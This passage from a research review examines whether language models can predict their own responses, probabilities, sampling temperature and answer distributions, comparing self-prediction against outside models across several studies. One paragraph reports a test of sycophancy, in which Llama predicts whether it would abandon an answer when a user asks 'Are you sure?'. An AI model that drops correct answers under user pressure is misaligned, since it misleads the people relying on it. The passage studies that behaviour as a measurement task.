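The researchers first trained Llama on its own responses, which changed its behaviour slightly. They then trained GPT-4o on responses from this trained version, using the same number and mix of examples. Finally, both models predicted the trained Llama's responses on the six new datasets. If anything, this procedure favours GPT-4o, because its examples came from the same version of Llama that it had to predict, whereas Llama's came from the version before training.

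Llama predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own responses with 49.4% accuracy, while a Llama trained on GPT-4o's behaviour reached 36.6%. A difference in general ability cannot explain these results, because each model predicted its own responses more accurately than the other model did. This advantage is much clearer than in the test by Kadavath and colleagues, where starting from the other model made little difference to forecasts of correctness. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

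More examples would probably not have closed the gap. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama was 30.8% after 1,000 training examples, 35.2% after 10,000 and 35.1% after 30,000. Changing the wording of the questions also made little difference. The questions addressed GPT-4o as "you" while the correct answers described another model, which might have put it at a disadvantage. But when Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model" in a test where GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, its accuracy changed only from 34.9% to 35.7%. GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

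The results are good evidence that Llama's network contains something that helps predict Llama's responses, but weaker evidence that Llama has information about its uncertainty. GPT-4o had seen many of Llama's countries and colours but none of its animals, and a list of countries doesn't reveal which animal Llama would add to sheep, lion and cow. Llama can work that out by starting to answer. The lack of examples cannot fully explain the advantage of self-prediction, though, because the advantage also appeared on new prompts from the six training datasets for every model except GPT-3.5.

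Binder and colleagues say that a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger second model with the same training data does not. This definition rules out some sources of the knowledge without identifying where it came from. They acknowledge that the fact might still be derivable from the data even if the second model fails to report it. In the experiment, the second model also had only examples of the first model's behaviour, not the first model's original training data, and they assume that this makes little difference.

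### Forecasts that follow the answer distribution

The results so far concern the greedy answer, but Binder and colleagues also tested whether the predictions follow the answer distribution at a temperature of 1. In their example, a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfectly calibrated prediction of the answer's second letter would give "a" a probability of 70%, since both "cat" and "bat" have it, and "e" a probability of 30%. Calibration here means agreement with how often the model gives a response, whether or not the response is correct.

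They used 1,000 prompts that the models had not seen in training. At a temperature of 1, they sampled twenty responses to each ordinary prompt and twenty predictions for the matching hypothetical question. For a question about the second letter, they calculated each letter's share of the responses and of the predictions. They grouped the letters into bands by their share of the responses, averaged both shares within each band, and took the difference between the two averages. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of these differences, so a lower figure means better calibration.

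On animal sequences, with the second letter as the property, Llama's deviation fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 after training on its own responses. GPT-4o had a deviation of 21.3 after training on Llama's responses. The table gives the figures for all four properties that Binder and colleagues compared. "Untrained" is the model before this training, and "outsider" is the other model after training on the first model's behaviour.

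| Model predicted | Property | Untrained | Outsider | Trained on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | First word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B | Second letter | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B | Choice fits a described value | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 70B | Choice is among named options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | First word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | Second letter | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
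| GPT-4o | Choice fits a described value | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | Choice is among named options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |

Training GPT-4o on its own responses gave the lowest deviation on every property. Training Llama on its own responses greatly improved its predictions about words and letters but barely improved those about the multiple-choice properties. Another model's predictions of whether Llama's choice would fit a described value were better calibrated than Llama's own.

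Because the measure averages within bands, it can hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose that 70% of the responses to each of two prompts have "a" as their second letter, and that the model predicts "a" every time for one prompt and 40% of the time for the other. The predictions average 70%, so the deviation is zero, even though each is off by 30 points. With only twenty responses per prompt, sampling error also puts some letters in the wrong band, so even perfect predictions would show some deviation.

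Binder and colleagues add that, when predicting a second letter, the trained models are also well calibrated for the second and third most likely choices. Llama's forecasts deviated by 12.3 points for the most common letter, 3.5 for the second and 3.4 for the third. GPT-4o's deviated by 22.1, 4.5 and 3.8, so its forecasts for the most common letter were far off. The smaller deviations are weaker evidence of calibration than they seem, because the second most common letter can't have a share above 50%, nor the third a share above a third, which leaves less room for error.

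It is still surprising that the forecasts follow the distribution at all, because the training examples contained only greedy answers, which don't show how often the model would respond differently. A model that had learned this task perfectly would always predict the letter of its greedy answer ("a" in the example), so its calibration would be poor.

The trained model's predictions may be spread out because it is uncertain what its greedy answer will be. It would be most uncertain when two responses are almost equally likely, so its uncertainty would correlate with the dispersion of its responses without measuring it. Another possibility is that the same candidate responses compete when the model predicts as when it responds. Binder and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that the model simulates a distribution of possible responses, not just the most likely one. The outside model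 must also have been uncertain about many of Llama's greedy answers, but for words and letters its predicted probabilities matched Llama's answer distribution much less closely. The spread in Llama's predictions about itself therefore has a cause that is at least partly specific to Llama.

### Whether this is forecasting without sampling

The model gave a single letter in each reply and never stated a distribution. The researchers obtained the forecast distribution by counting twenty of these letters. This method doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to find out how widely the model's animals vary, because making twenty predictions takes as many queries as generating twenty animals.

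The match between the two distributions might also require no self-knowledge. Training may have taught the model to treat the hypothetical question as a request for the second letter of the next animal. The predictions would then vary in the same way as the responses, because the same process produces both, with an added step to pick out the letter. Similarly, a person can learn how often a sealed random-number machine prints a number ending in 7 by running it many times and counting, without knowing how it works. Stating that share before running the machine would require such knowledge.

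But a language model differs from the machine because the random draw happens outside the network. The network therefore cannot pick "cat" in one run and "bear" in the next and then read off the letter. A letter is normally a single token, so if the model in the example predicts "a" in about 70% of runs, the network must have given "a" a probability of about 0.7 in one pass. This means it combined the probabilities of "cat" and "bat" before the draw.

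Sampling the predictions twenty times therefore only estimated probabilities that the network had already computed. An observer who can see next-token probabilities could read the forecast from one query, without generating any animals. This holds only for properties that fit in one token.

The calibration result supports the claim that a network can compute the distribution of a simple property of its response without first sampling one. It does not show that the model can report this distribution to a user. The model would have to write a probability such as "70%" in a single reply, but the probabilities used to sample its tokens are not part of its input (see the first section). A direct test would be to ask the model for its three most likely responses and the probability of each, but Binder and colleagues trained their models only to name one property of one response.

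### Changing the model's behaviour

A model that had only memorized facts about itself would keep repeating them after its behaviour changed. To test for this, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own responses and trained it further on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to ordinary prompts. This also changed how GPT-4o responded to some prompts that were not in the further training. None of the new examples contained a hypothetical question, so they did not show the model what its new predictions should be.

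They then asked GPT-4o hypothetical questions about held-out prompts on which the relevant property of its response had changed. Averaged over the properties, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

The size of the difference varied by property. Predictions of the first word matched the new behaviour in 43.6% of cases and the old in 22.5%. For the third letter, 24.9% matched the new behaviour and 18.3% the old. When the question was whether a choice would fit a described value, 76.0% matched the new behaviour and 24.0% the old. The last two figures add up to 100% because a yes-or-no answer can only change to its opposite, so random guessing would match each behaviour 50% of the time.

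Further training can also make a model's responses less varied and therefore easier to predict. To control for this, Binder and colleagues adjusted the test prompts so that guessing the most common answer would work equally well before and after the change. On average, 36.3% of predictions then matched the new behaviour and 21.3% matched the old, almost the same as before the adjustment. GPT-4's results were similar, at 33.6% and 12.2%. Llama's were weaker, at 30.4% and 19.5%, and on the question about named options 69.6% of its predictions still matched its old behaviour.

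These results count against the idea that GPT-4o was relying on a fixed store of facts about its earlier responses. They are weaker evidence for privileged access, because the test did not include an outside predictor. Training on Claude's responses may have given GPT-4o a new general idea of what a response looks like, which would affect its predictions as well as its behaviour. Binder and colleagues present the result as indirect evidence because they think the new behaviour is unlikely to be fully predictable from the thousand examples. They also found that training on more of Claude's responses made the models lose their ability to predict themselves.

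### Self-simulation and its limits

Binder and colleagues propose self-simulation as the mechanism. In their illustration, a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers compute the likely continuation, "Fuji", as they would for the ordinary prompt, and its later layers extract the second letter, "u", for output. This would explain why a model predicts its own responses better than other models do, since their different layers compute different continuations. It would also explain the changed-behaviour result, because training that changes the computed continuation changes both the response and the prediction.

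Self-simulation should work best for the start of a response, because the network computes probabilities for only the next token in one pass. The second word usually depends on which first word the software draws. To predict the second word, the network would have to simulate several steps at once and combine the results over all the likely first words. The accuracies after training fit this expectation.

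| Model | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 1st word | 2nd word | 3rd word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 61.6% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama 70B | 63.7% | 47.7% | 30.0% | 67.3% | 12.2% | 6.1% |

Accuracy falls very steeply from the first word to the second. It also falls from the first letter to the third, although those letters usually belong to the same word. The drop across letters may have more to do with spelling than with simulation, because the models process tokens and have to recall which letters a token contains.

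Most models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the property depended on a long response. Binder and colleagues asked each model to predict the name of the main character in a story it would write, whether its film review would be positive or negative, and roughly how many words a response would contain. They suggest that these properties require the network to simulate too many tokens in one pass. If so, self-simulation could help a model predict an answer it gives immediately, but not one it reaches after a page of written reasoning.

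All of this evidence comes from the models' replies. Binder and colleagues describe the mechanism as speculation. They did not look for a simulated "Fuji" in the activations, but they expected that later work could do so in open-weight models such as Llama.

Training on letters, words and choices also did not make GPT-4o better at predicting whether its answers to questions would be right. The training therefore did not give it a general ability to report its uncertainty.

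A model can predict itself well without doing so better than another model can. In the preprint of the same paper, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a form of sycophancy by training Llama to predict whether it would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%, but a GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour reached 76.5%. Llama had no advantage even though a multiple-choice answer is short, but to simulate its behaviour it would have to work out its first answer and then its reaction to the challenge. Another model may do well by learning which kinds of question Llama changes its answer on.

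### Tests on more varied behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied the same comparison between a model and an outsider to a much wider range of behaviour. They built an automated system that samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, most taken from real chatbot conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt, samples again and measures how the frequency of the behaviour changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

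From these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims that a particular edit would change how often a particular behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the change was 15 points or less, and left out the cases in between. A model that judges such a claim is predicting a shift in its own answer distribution. It sees the original prompt, one of its responses and the claim, and answers yes or no.

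Karvonen and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 23,944 claims about itself, and trained a separate copy of each on the same number of claims about the other. On about 1,500 new claims about Qwen and 1,400 about Llama, the model trained on claims about the other did as well as the model trained on claims about itself. All four trained models approached or matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model given the same text but not trained on either model's behaviour. The researchers conclude that they have no evidence that the models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

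The task differs from the one in *Looking Inward* in ways that would favour an outsider. The outsider can read one of the model's actual responses, which may contain a clear sign of what caused the behaviour. Most responses are also long, and to simulate the effect of an edit, the model would have to estimate how often a behaviour occurs under two different prompts. If self-simulation works only for the first few tokens, it could contribute little here. The models are also much smaller than Llama 70B, and GPT-3.5, the weakest model in *Looking Inward*, had almost no advantage either.

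Training might also have hidden an advantage by changing the model. The claims describe the original Qwen, so as training alters Qwen, it is increasingly predicting a different model. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this with a penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary next-token probabilities close to those of the original. Qwen's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed essentially the same, but its predictions did not improve. The change to Qwen during training is therefore unlikely to explain the missing advantage, though they describe this experiment as preliminary.

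According to Karvonen and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, found the opposite, a self-prediction advantage. The researchers planted a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and trained a model to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. This is a narrow version of the same task, with one known cue and one kind of response. Both groups used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so model size cannot explain why their results differ.

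Karvonen and colleagues are unsure of the reason. Privileged access may be a fragile effect that appears only with some models and tasks. They point out that Llama 70B had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's sycophancy, which they regard as a similar task. Alternatively, both the model and the outsider may have to learn the target's general habits before private information can make a difference. Those habits are quick to learn when there is a single kind of hint, but 23,944 examples may not be enough to learn them across thousands of different behaviours. In that case, the model trained on itself should start to outperform the outsider as the training set grows.

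## Whether stated judgements follow a model's own probabilities and temperature

The models in *Looking Inward* became good at predicting their own responses only after training for that task. Most models in use have had no such training, but people still ask them what they would say and how likely they would be to say it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models without this training have any access to the probabilities they assign to text. It studied grammar and word choice, where researchers can calculate a model's probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

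### Two measurements of one preference

Song and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from four families, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". For the direct measurement, they calculated how probable the model made each sentence and took the difference between the logarithms:

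ΔDirect = ln P(S₁) − ln P(S₂)

If the model makes the first sentence ten times as probable as the second, ΔDirect is ln 10, or about 2.3.

For the second measurement, they asked the model which sentence was better, 1 or 2, and read the probabilities of the two digits. A model may favour one digit whatever the sentences are, so they asked again with the sentences in the opposite order and averaged the two results:

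ΔMeta = ½ [ln P("1" | S₁ first) − ln P("2" | S₁ first) + ln P("2" | S₂ first) − ln P("1" | S₂ first)]

If the model gives the digit for S₁ a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, and the remaining probability goes to the other digit, ΔMeta is about 0.90. The main statistic is the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect across items. It would be 1 if the stated preferences rose and fell exactly in step with the probabilities, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

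The second experiment used the same measurements for single words. The model saw the beginning of a text, such as "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their", and two possible next words, "base" and "untrained". The items came from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, with a thousand from each. The last two sets have no correct answers, so if a model's answers and probabilities agree there, it isn't because both are right.

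By both measurements, the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance and nearly always chose the real word on Wikipedia and news text, so they evidently understood the questions. But on grammar, the two measurements often gave different answers. Cohen's kappa was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model.

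### A near-identical model as the control

A weak correlation could still reflect some self-knowledge if a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. Song and colleagues therefore correlated each model's answers with every model's probabilities.

An unrelated model is a poor control for testing whether a model uses its own probabilities when it judges sentences. Suppose model A learned from British newspapers and model B from American ones. A gives "the team are winning" a high probability and also rates it acceptable when asked, having learned both from the same newspapers. A's answers therefore match its own probabilities better than they match B's, even if A never uses those probabilities when it answers. A third model with the same training as A would have nearly the same probabilities, so A's answers should match them almost as well as they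 match A's own. If they still matched A's own clearly better, shared training would not be a sufficient explanation.

The OLMo 2 models come close to such a control. They include several versions at each of two sizes, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Versions of the same size were trained on the same data in different orders, or made by averaging the weights from such runs. The table compares how well each OLMo model's answers correlated with its own probabilities and with those of the other OLMo models.

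| Items | Own probabilities | Other OLMo models' probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs that divided the models | 0.134 | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.363 | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.361 | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.398 | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.161 | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.188 | 0.180 | +0.008 |

Five of the six differences are positive, but none is statistically significant. Similarity alone could produce advantages this small, because the comparison group also includes models of the other size, whose probabilities are less similar.

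Across all 21 models, answers correlated better with another model's probabilities when the two models were more alike. After Song and colleagues adjusted for this, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than those of less closely related models, by about 0.05 in the first experiment. The adjustment itself may account for this gap. It assumes that correlation rises in a straight line with similarity, and each model's similarity to itself is exactly 1. If the relationship levels off near 1, the adjustment will make a model's match with itself look too low. The gap therefore doesn't show that models have better access to other models' probabilities than to their own.

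Using a near-identical model as a control guards against false positives but also makes a real effect hard to detect. Suppose that model A's answers depend on its own probabilities and correlate with them at 0.15, and that model B's probabilities correlate with A's at 0.95. A's answers will then correlate with B's probabilities at about 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.14, so the difference between the two correlations will be less than 0.01. Ashuach and colleagues faced a similar problem with shared correctness and scored their probes only on questions where the two models differed. Song and colleagues removed sentence pairs on which nearly all 21 models agreed, but they did not select pairs on which near-identical models differed.

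The comparison therefore can't rule out a small amount of self-access. The low correlations are more informative for forecasting because they don't depend on the control. For sentences on which models disagree, asking one of these models what it prefers reveals little about its probabilities, whatever its answers are based on.

### Questions about language and questions about the model

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their result is null and that larger, closed models might behave differently. They are less cautious in the abstract they posted with the final version, where they write that language models "cannot introspect".

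One objection is that many of the prompts asked about English rather than about the model. The answer to "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" doesn't depend on what the model tends to write. Similarly, a person who habitually says "between you and I" may know it's considered incorrect and say so if asked. Their judgement would differ from their usage, but this wouldn't be a failure of self-knowledge.

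A model's stated judgements can also differ from its probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested whether 17 models can identify which word in a sentence should be stressed. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family were much more accurate when asked to choose between the sentences than when Pasternak compared the sentences' probabilities. He suggests that models rarely write words in capitals unprompted, which distorts the probabilities but not the judgements. When he replaced the capitals and other common markers of stress with random symbols, accuracy fell proportionally more for the probabilities than for the choices, as this explanation predicts. He compares the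 two measurements to producing and understanding speech, and treats neither as the true measure of a model's linguistic knowledge.

Three of Song and colleagues' eight grammar prompts and two of their six word prompts asked what the model itself would produce. One of the grammar prompts addressed it "as a large language model". The published correlations are averages over all the prompts, so they would understate an advantage limited to these few. But if the advantage on random words, which averaged 0.008, came entirely from two of the six prompts, it would still be only 0.024 on those two. It could be larger only if the other prompts showed the opposite effect, which seems unlikely. The wording of the prompts therefore doesn't explain the result, though comparing the results prompt by prompt would be a better test.

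The lack of training is a more serious objection. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that language models do not observe their internal states in ordinary training, so they can learn only indirect associations with those states. The OLMo models in the strictest comparison were also base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A separate analysis of models with at least 70 billion parameters found no self-advantage either, but it had no near-identical versions to compare.

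Geiping trained open-weight models to report their own internal states. After an ordinary exchange, a second question quotes a word from it and asks, for example, what probability the model gave to the next token, or how high the entropy of its next-token distribution was. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer questions about this entropy without losing other abilities. The labels are computed from the current model throughout training. Labels from an earlier version would describe states the model no longer has, so it could match them only by using clues in the text.

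This suggests that the negative result reflects ordinary training more than a permanent limit. But part of the entropy can be estimated from the text alone, since anyone can guess that "United States of" has a more predictable continuation than "I went to the". Geiping therefore requires that a report change when the internal state changes, even if the visible text stays the same. The entropy also measures only the spread of the next token, not of complete answers. And Karvonen and colleagues, who compared models trained on their own behaviour with outsiders, found that training doesn't always give a model an advantage in predicting itself.

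### Inferring the temperature from a finished sentence

The probabilities in these experiments are properties of the network. An answer distribution also depends on the temperature. Temperature does not change the network's weights or the scores it computes for a given text, but it does affect which tokens the software draws, so a model might be able to infer the temperature from text it has already written.

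Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, present a case in which a model's judgement of its temperature seems to follow the actual setting. When they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it did not have one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents", and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan offer these as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

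Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In the temperature example, the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model reasons from that style to its report. In another example, Gemini described writing a poem and claimed to have read the lines aloud several times. This does not count as introspection, because the description most likely comes from how human writers talk about their work. Comșa and Shanahan call their definition lightweight. It does not require a special inner view, and it fits theories that people learn about their own minds largely as they learn about other people's.

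Under this definition, a model could also introspect by sampling. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model might generate several answers without showing them to the user, compare them, and base its reported uncertainty on how similar they are. The report would be accurate and have the right kind of cause, but it would still require generating several answers.

### The reply

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025), Harvey Lederman and the three researchers behind the grammar study argue that this definition is too weak. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can say correctly whether they have a fever, and their body temperature caused the reading, but nobody would call this introspection. The paper proposes that a model introspects only if it gets information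 about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Drawing ten answers and comparing them fails this test, because anyone who can query the model can do the same. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) draws on this argument to define what it calls strict privileged access.

Song, Lederman and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Google no longer offered the original Gemini models. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence of any kind about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting.

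In a second study, they kept the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three judgements:

| Judgement | Who judges the temperature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The model that wrote the sentence, in the same reply | No better than guessing |
| Prediction by the same model | The same model, given the prompt and sentence in a new conversation | No better than guessing |
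| Prediction by other models | Another model, given the same prompt and sentence | No better than guessing |

Guessing would be right about half the time, because the two ranges contain the same number of settings. Self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by other models. At this accuracy, the models do not even satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires the report to be correct.

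However, a tie between judges who are all guessing is weak evidence about privileged access. None of them could infer the temperature, so the tie doesn't show that a model and an outsider would do equally well if both could. The comparison was also slightly unfair to self-reflection, because the software sampled each model's self-report at the temperature under test, which was as high as 2, but made the separate predictions at temperature 0, which removes the randomness of sampling.

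The sentences may also have contained little visible evidence of the temperature. Suppose the network gives one word a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02 at a temperature of 1. The likelier word has a probability of 0.9996 at a temperature of 0.5 and still has 0.93 at 1.5, so the software usually draws the same word at either setting and the reader learns almost nothing. The rarer word is about 170 times as probable at 1.5 as at 0.5, so its appearance is strong evidence of a high temperature for anyone who knows the network's probabilities.

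A model could have an advantage over outsiders here, because it can recompute something close to its original probabilities when it rereads its sentence, whereas another model can only approximate them. The models in the study showed no sign of using this information, but like the models in the grammar experiments, they had no special training to do so.

### Forecasts made before any text exists

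A model forecasts how often it will give each answer before it writes the sentence that could reveal the temperature. Unless the prompt or earlier conversation contains a clue, the network receives the same input at every temperature and computes the same probabilities for each possible forecast. The temperature affects only how the software draws the forecast's words, which adds noise but no information.

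Suppose a model answers in a single token and gives Paris a probability of 0.7 at a temperature of 1. If it had perfect access to its network but did not know the sampling temperature, it would forecast 0.7. In the first section's example, a probability of 0.7 became 0.91 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.52 at 2, so the forecast would be off by about 20 percentage points at either setting, even though the model was right about its own network. Failing to track a hidden temperature is therefore not evidence that a model lacks access to its underlying probabilities.

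Stating the temperature in the prompt supplies the missing information, but the model still has to work out its effect. For single-token answers, the rescaling rule from the first section is enough. For longer answers, the shares at one temperature do not determine the shares at another. In the earlier example with three possible openings, Paris's share fell from 0.60 at a temperature of 1 to 0.42 at a temperature of 0.25. Applying the single-token rule to the shares would give 0.84, because it treats Paris as a single option when two openings lead to it. To forecast correctly, the model would need the probability of each way of reaching an answer, not just each answer's overall share.

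An experiment can avoid most of this difficulty by sampling answers at the same temperature in training and testing. A temperature of 1 is a natural choice because, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes, it leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged. A forecaster trained on samples at that temperature can learn how often each answer appears without representing the temperature itself, but its forecasts will be wrong for users who choose a different one.

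Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. The models tested in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) included 33 that reject or ignore a requested temperature, so those models' responses were sampled under the provider's own configuration. A forecast for such a model can apply only to its output distribution under that configuration, and researchers can score it only if the provider leaves the configuration unchanged while they collect samples.

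## Describing all the likely answers in a single reply

Each forecast in the previous sections was a percentage, a letter, or a yes or no. A user who wants to know how a model's answers would vary might prefer a sentence such as "most likely Paris, but possibly Lyon or Marseille". In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can write such a sentence about their own answers without sampling them first. The group, most of whom work at Apple, released an earlier version in May 2025 as *Self-reflective Uncertainties*.

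### Scoring a summary against real samples

A summary is a piece of text and an answer distribution is a set of probabilities, so it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between them. Kirchhof and colleagues start from what a perfect summary would do. Someone who had read it could predict the model's next answer exactly as well as someone who had read a large set of sampled answers. If A is the set of samples, S the summary and B a fresh answer, then

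P(B | S) = P(B | A).

To score a model's summary of its likely answers, researchers draw 50 answers from the model at a temperature of 1, then draw another answer and remove one word from it. A second model, the judge, is given the question, the summary and the answer with the gap, and assigns a probability to every word that could fill it. The judge then does the same with the 50 answers in place of the summary. The score is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, so a lower score is better.

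In the paper's example, the question is who was the first Australian prime minister, and the judge predicts the missing word in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901". Given a summary that puts Edmund Barton at 70% and mentions two other names, the judge assigns a probability of 0.70 to "Barton" and 0.28 to "Deakin". Given the samples instead, it assigns 0.78 and 0.18. The distance between the two distributions is about 0.10. Kirchhof and colleagues repeat this for every word except very common ones in 50 fresh answers, and average over a thousand questions from each of three trivia sets.

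Kirchhof and colleagues also prove that matching guesses for every gap would make the summary perfect, as long as every sentence has a probability above zero. You can turn any sentence into any other of the same length by changing one word at a time, and the guesses for each gap determine how much each change raises or lowers the sentence's probability. If the guesses match, the summary and the samples imply the same ratio between the probabilities of any two sentences. Because the probabilities add up to 1 in both cases, each sentence must have the same probability in both. In practice, the judge only approximates these probabilities. They used Qwen2.5 7B as the judge, and a version ten times larger gave similar results.

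This example shows what affects the score. A model was asked who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. It gave Wilhelm Röntgen in four of seven answers, Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman in two, and Henri Becquerel in one. Some answers also included what the prize was for. The scores are in thousandths.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen | 102 |
| Most likely Becquerel, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Röntgen | 92 |
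| Most likely Röntgen, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman or Becquerel | 84 |
| The same, adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays | 78 |

A summary that names the alternatives scores better even if it puts the wrong one first, and better still if it puts the right one first. But the last summary still scores 78, partly because it leaves out the work of Lorentz and Zeeman and partly because the judge's guesses are noisy. A score is therefore of little use except for comparison with other scores on the same questions.

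Mentioning X-rays improves the score even though it doesn't change who won. SelfReflect measures how well a summary represents the full text of the replies, not just the answer distribution defined in the first section. A summary with exactly the right names and probabilities would still lose points for leaving out details.

The measure is also better at detecting missing answers than wrong probabilities. It scored a good summary higher than a shortened version of it in 93% of pairs, and it agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as individual raters agreed with each other. But it scored a summary with correct percentages higher than a bare list joined by "or" in only 80% of pairs. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers could calculate how far a summary's percentages were from the real ones. The rank correlation between that distance and the score was 0.65 for individual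 questions, though averages over thousands of questions are more reliable.

### One answer against several

Kirchhof and colleagues compared four kinds of reply. The first was the greedy answer, which mentions no alternatives. The second was a prompted summary, where they asked the model to summarize all possible answers and indicate which were more likely. The third was a reasoned summary, where the model first wrote out reasoning about the possibilities. For the fourth, they sampled 10 or 20 answers from the model and gave them back to it to summarize. The table shows five of the twenty models, with scores in thousandths.

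| Model | Greedy answer | Prompted summary | Reasoned summary | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | – | 96 | 85 |

For the larger models, asking for all the possible answers either left the score unchanged or made it worse, and reasoning first made it worse still. A few small models improved slightly. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, improved from 94 with its greedy answer to 92 with a reasoned summary, compared with 87 when it could read its own samples.

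When Qwen2.5 72B had its samples to read, its summaries scored 88 on a separate set of questions. Summaries that people wrote from such samples scored 90, so writing the summary is evidently not the difficulty. Sampling also adds only about a second, because these answers are short. Averaged over the models, a reasoned summary took 2.5 seconds and a summary of ten samples took 3.7.

The table's results for reasoning models are hard to interpret because Kirchhof and colleagues sampled the answers with reasoning turned off but had the models write their summaries with reasoning turned on. Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3 showed that the same weights can have quite different answer distributions in the two modes. Qwen3 32B may therefore have described the answers it would give after reasoning instead of the sampled answers. For two other reasoning models, QwQ 32B and a distilled version of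 DeepSeek R1, the researchers found no way to turn reasoning off, so they sampled answers from Qwen2.5 32B instead. Those two models' scores of 105 and 108, against 96 for the greedy answer, therefore measure how well they described another model's answers.

The greedy answer is hard to beat because it is often a complete description of the model's likely answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer in every sample for half of the questions, and on those questions, adding any alternative makes a summary worse. A model that always lists alternatives has to gain more on the other half than it loses on these. The proportion of questions with only one sampled answer varied greatly between the three question sets, so comparing the sets can test how much this explains the greedy answer's strength.

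| Questions | All samples gave one answer | Greedy answer | Prompted summary | Reasoned summary | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 18% | 95 | 99 | 100 | 87 |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 89 | 94 | 98 | 83 |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 87 | 89 | 90 | 83 |

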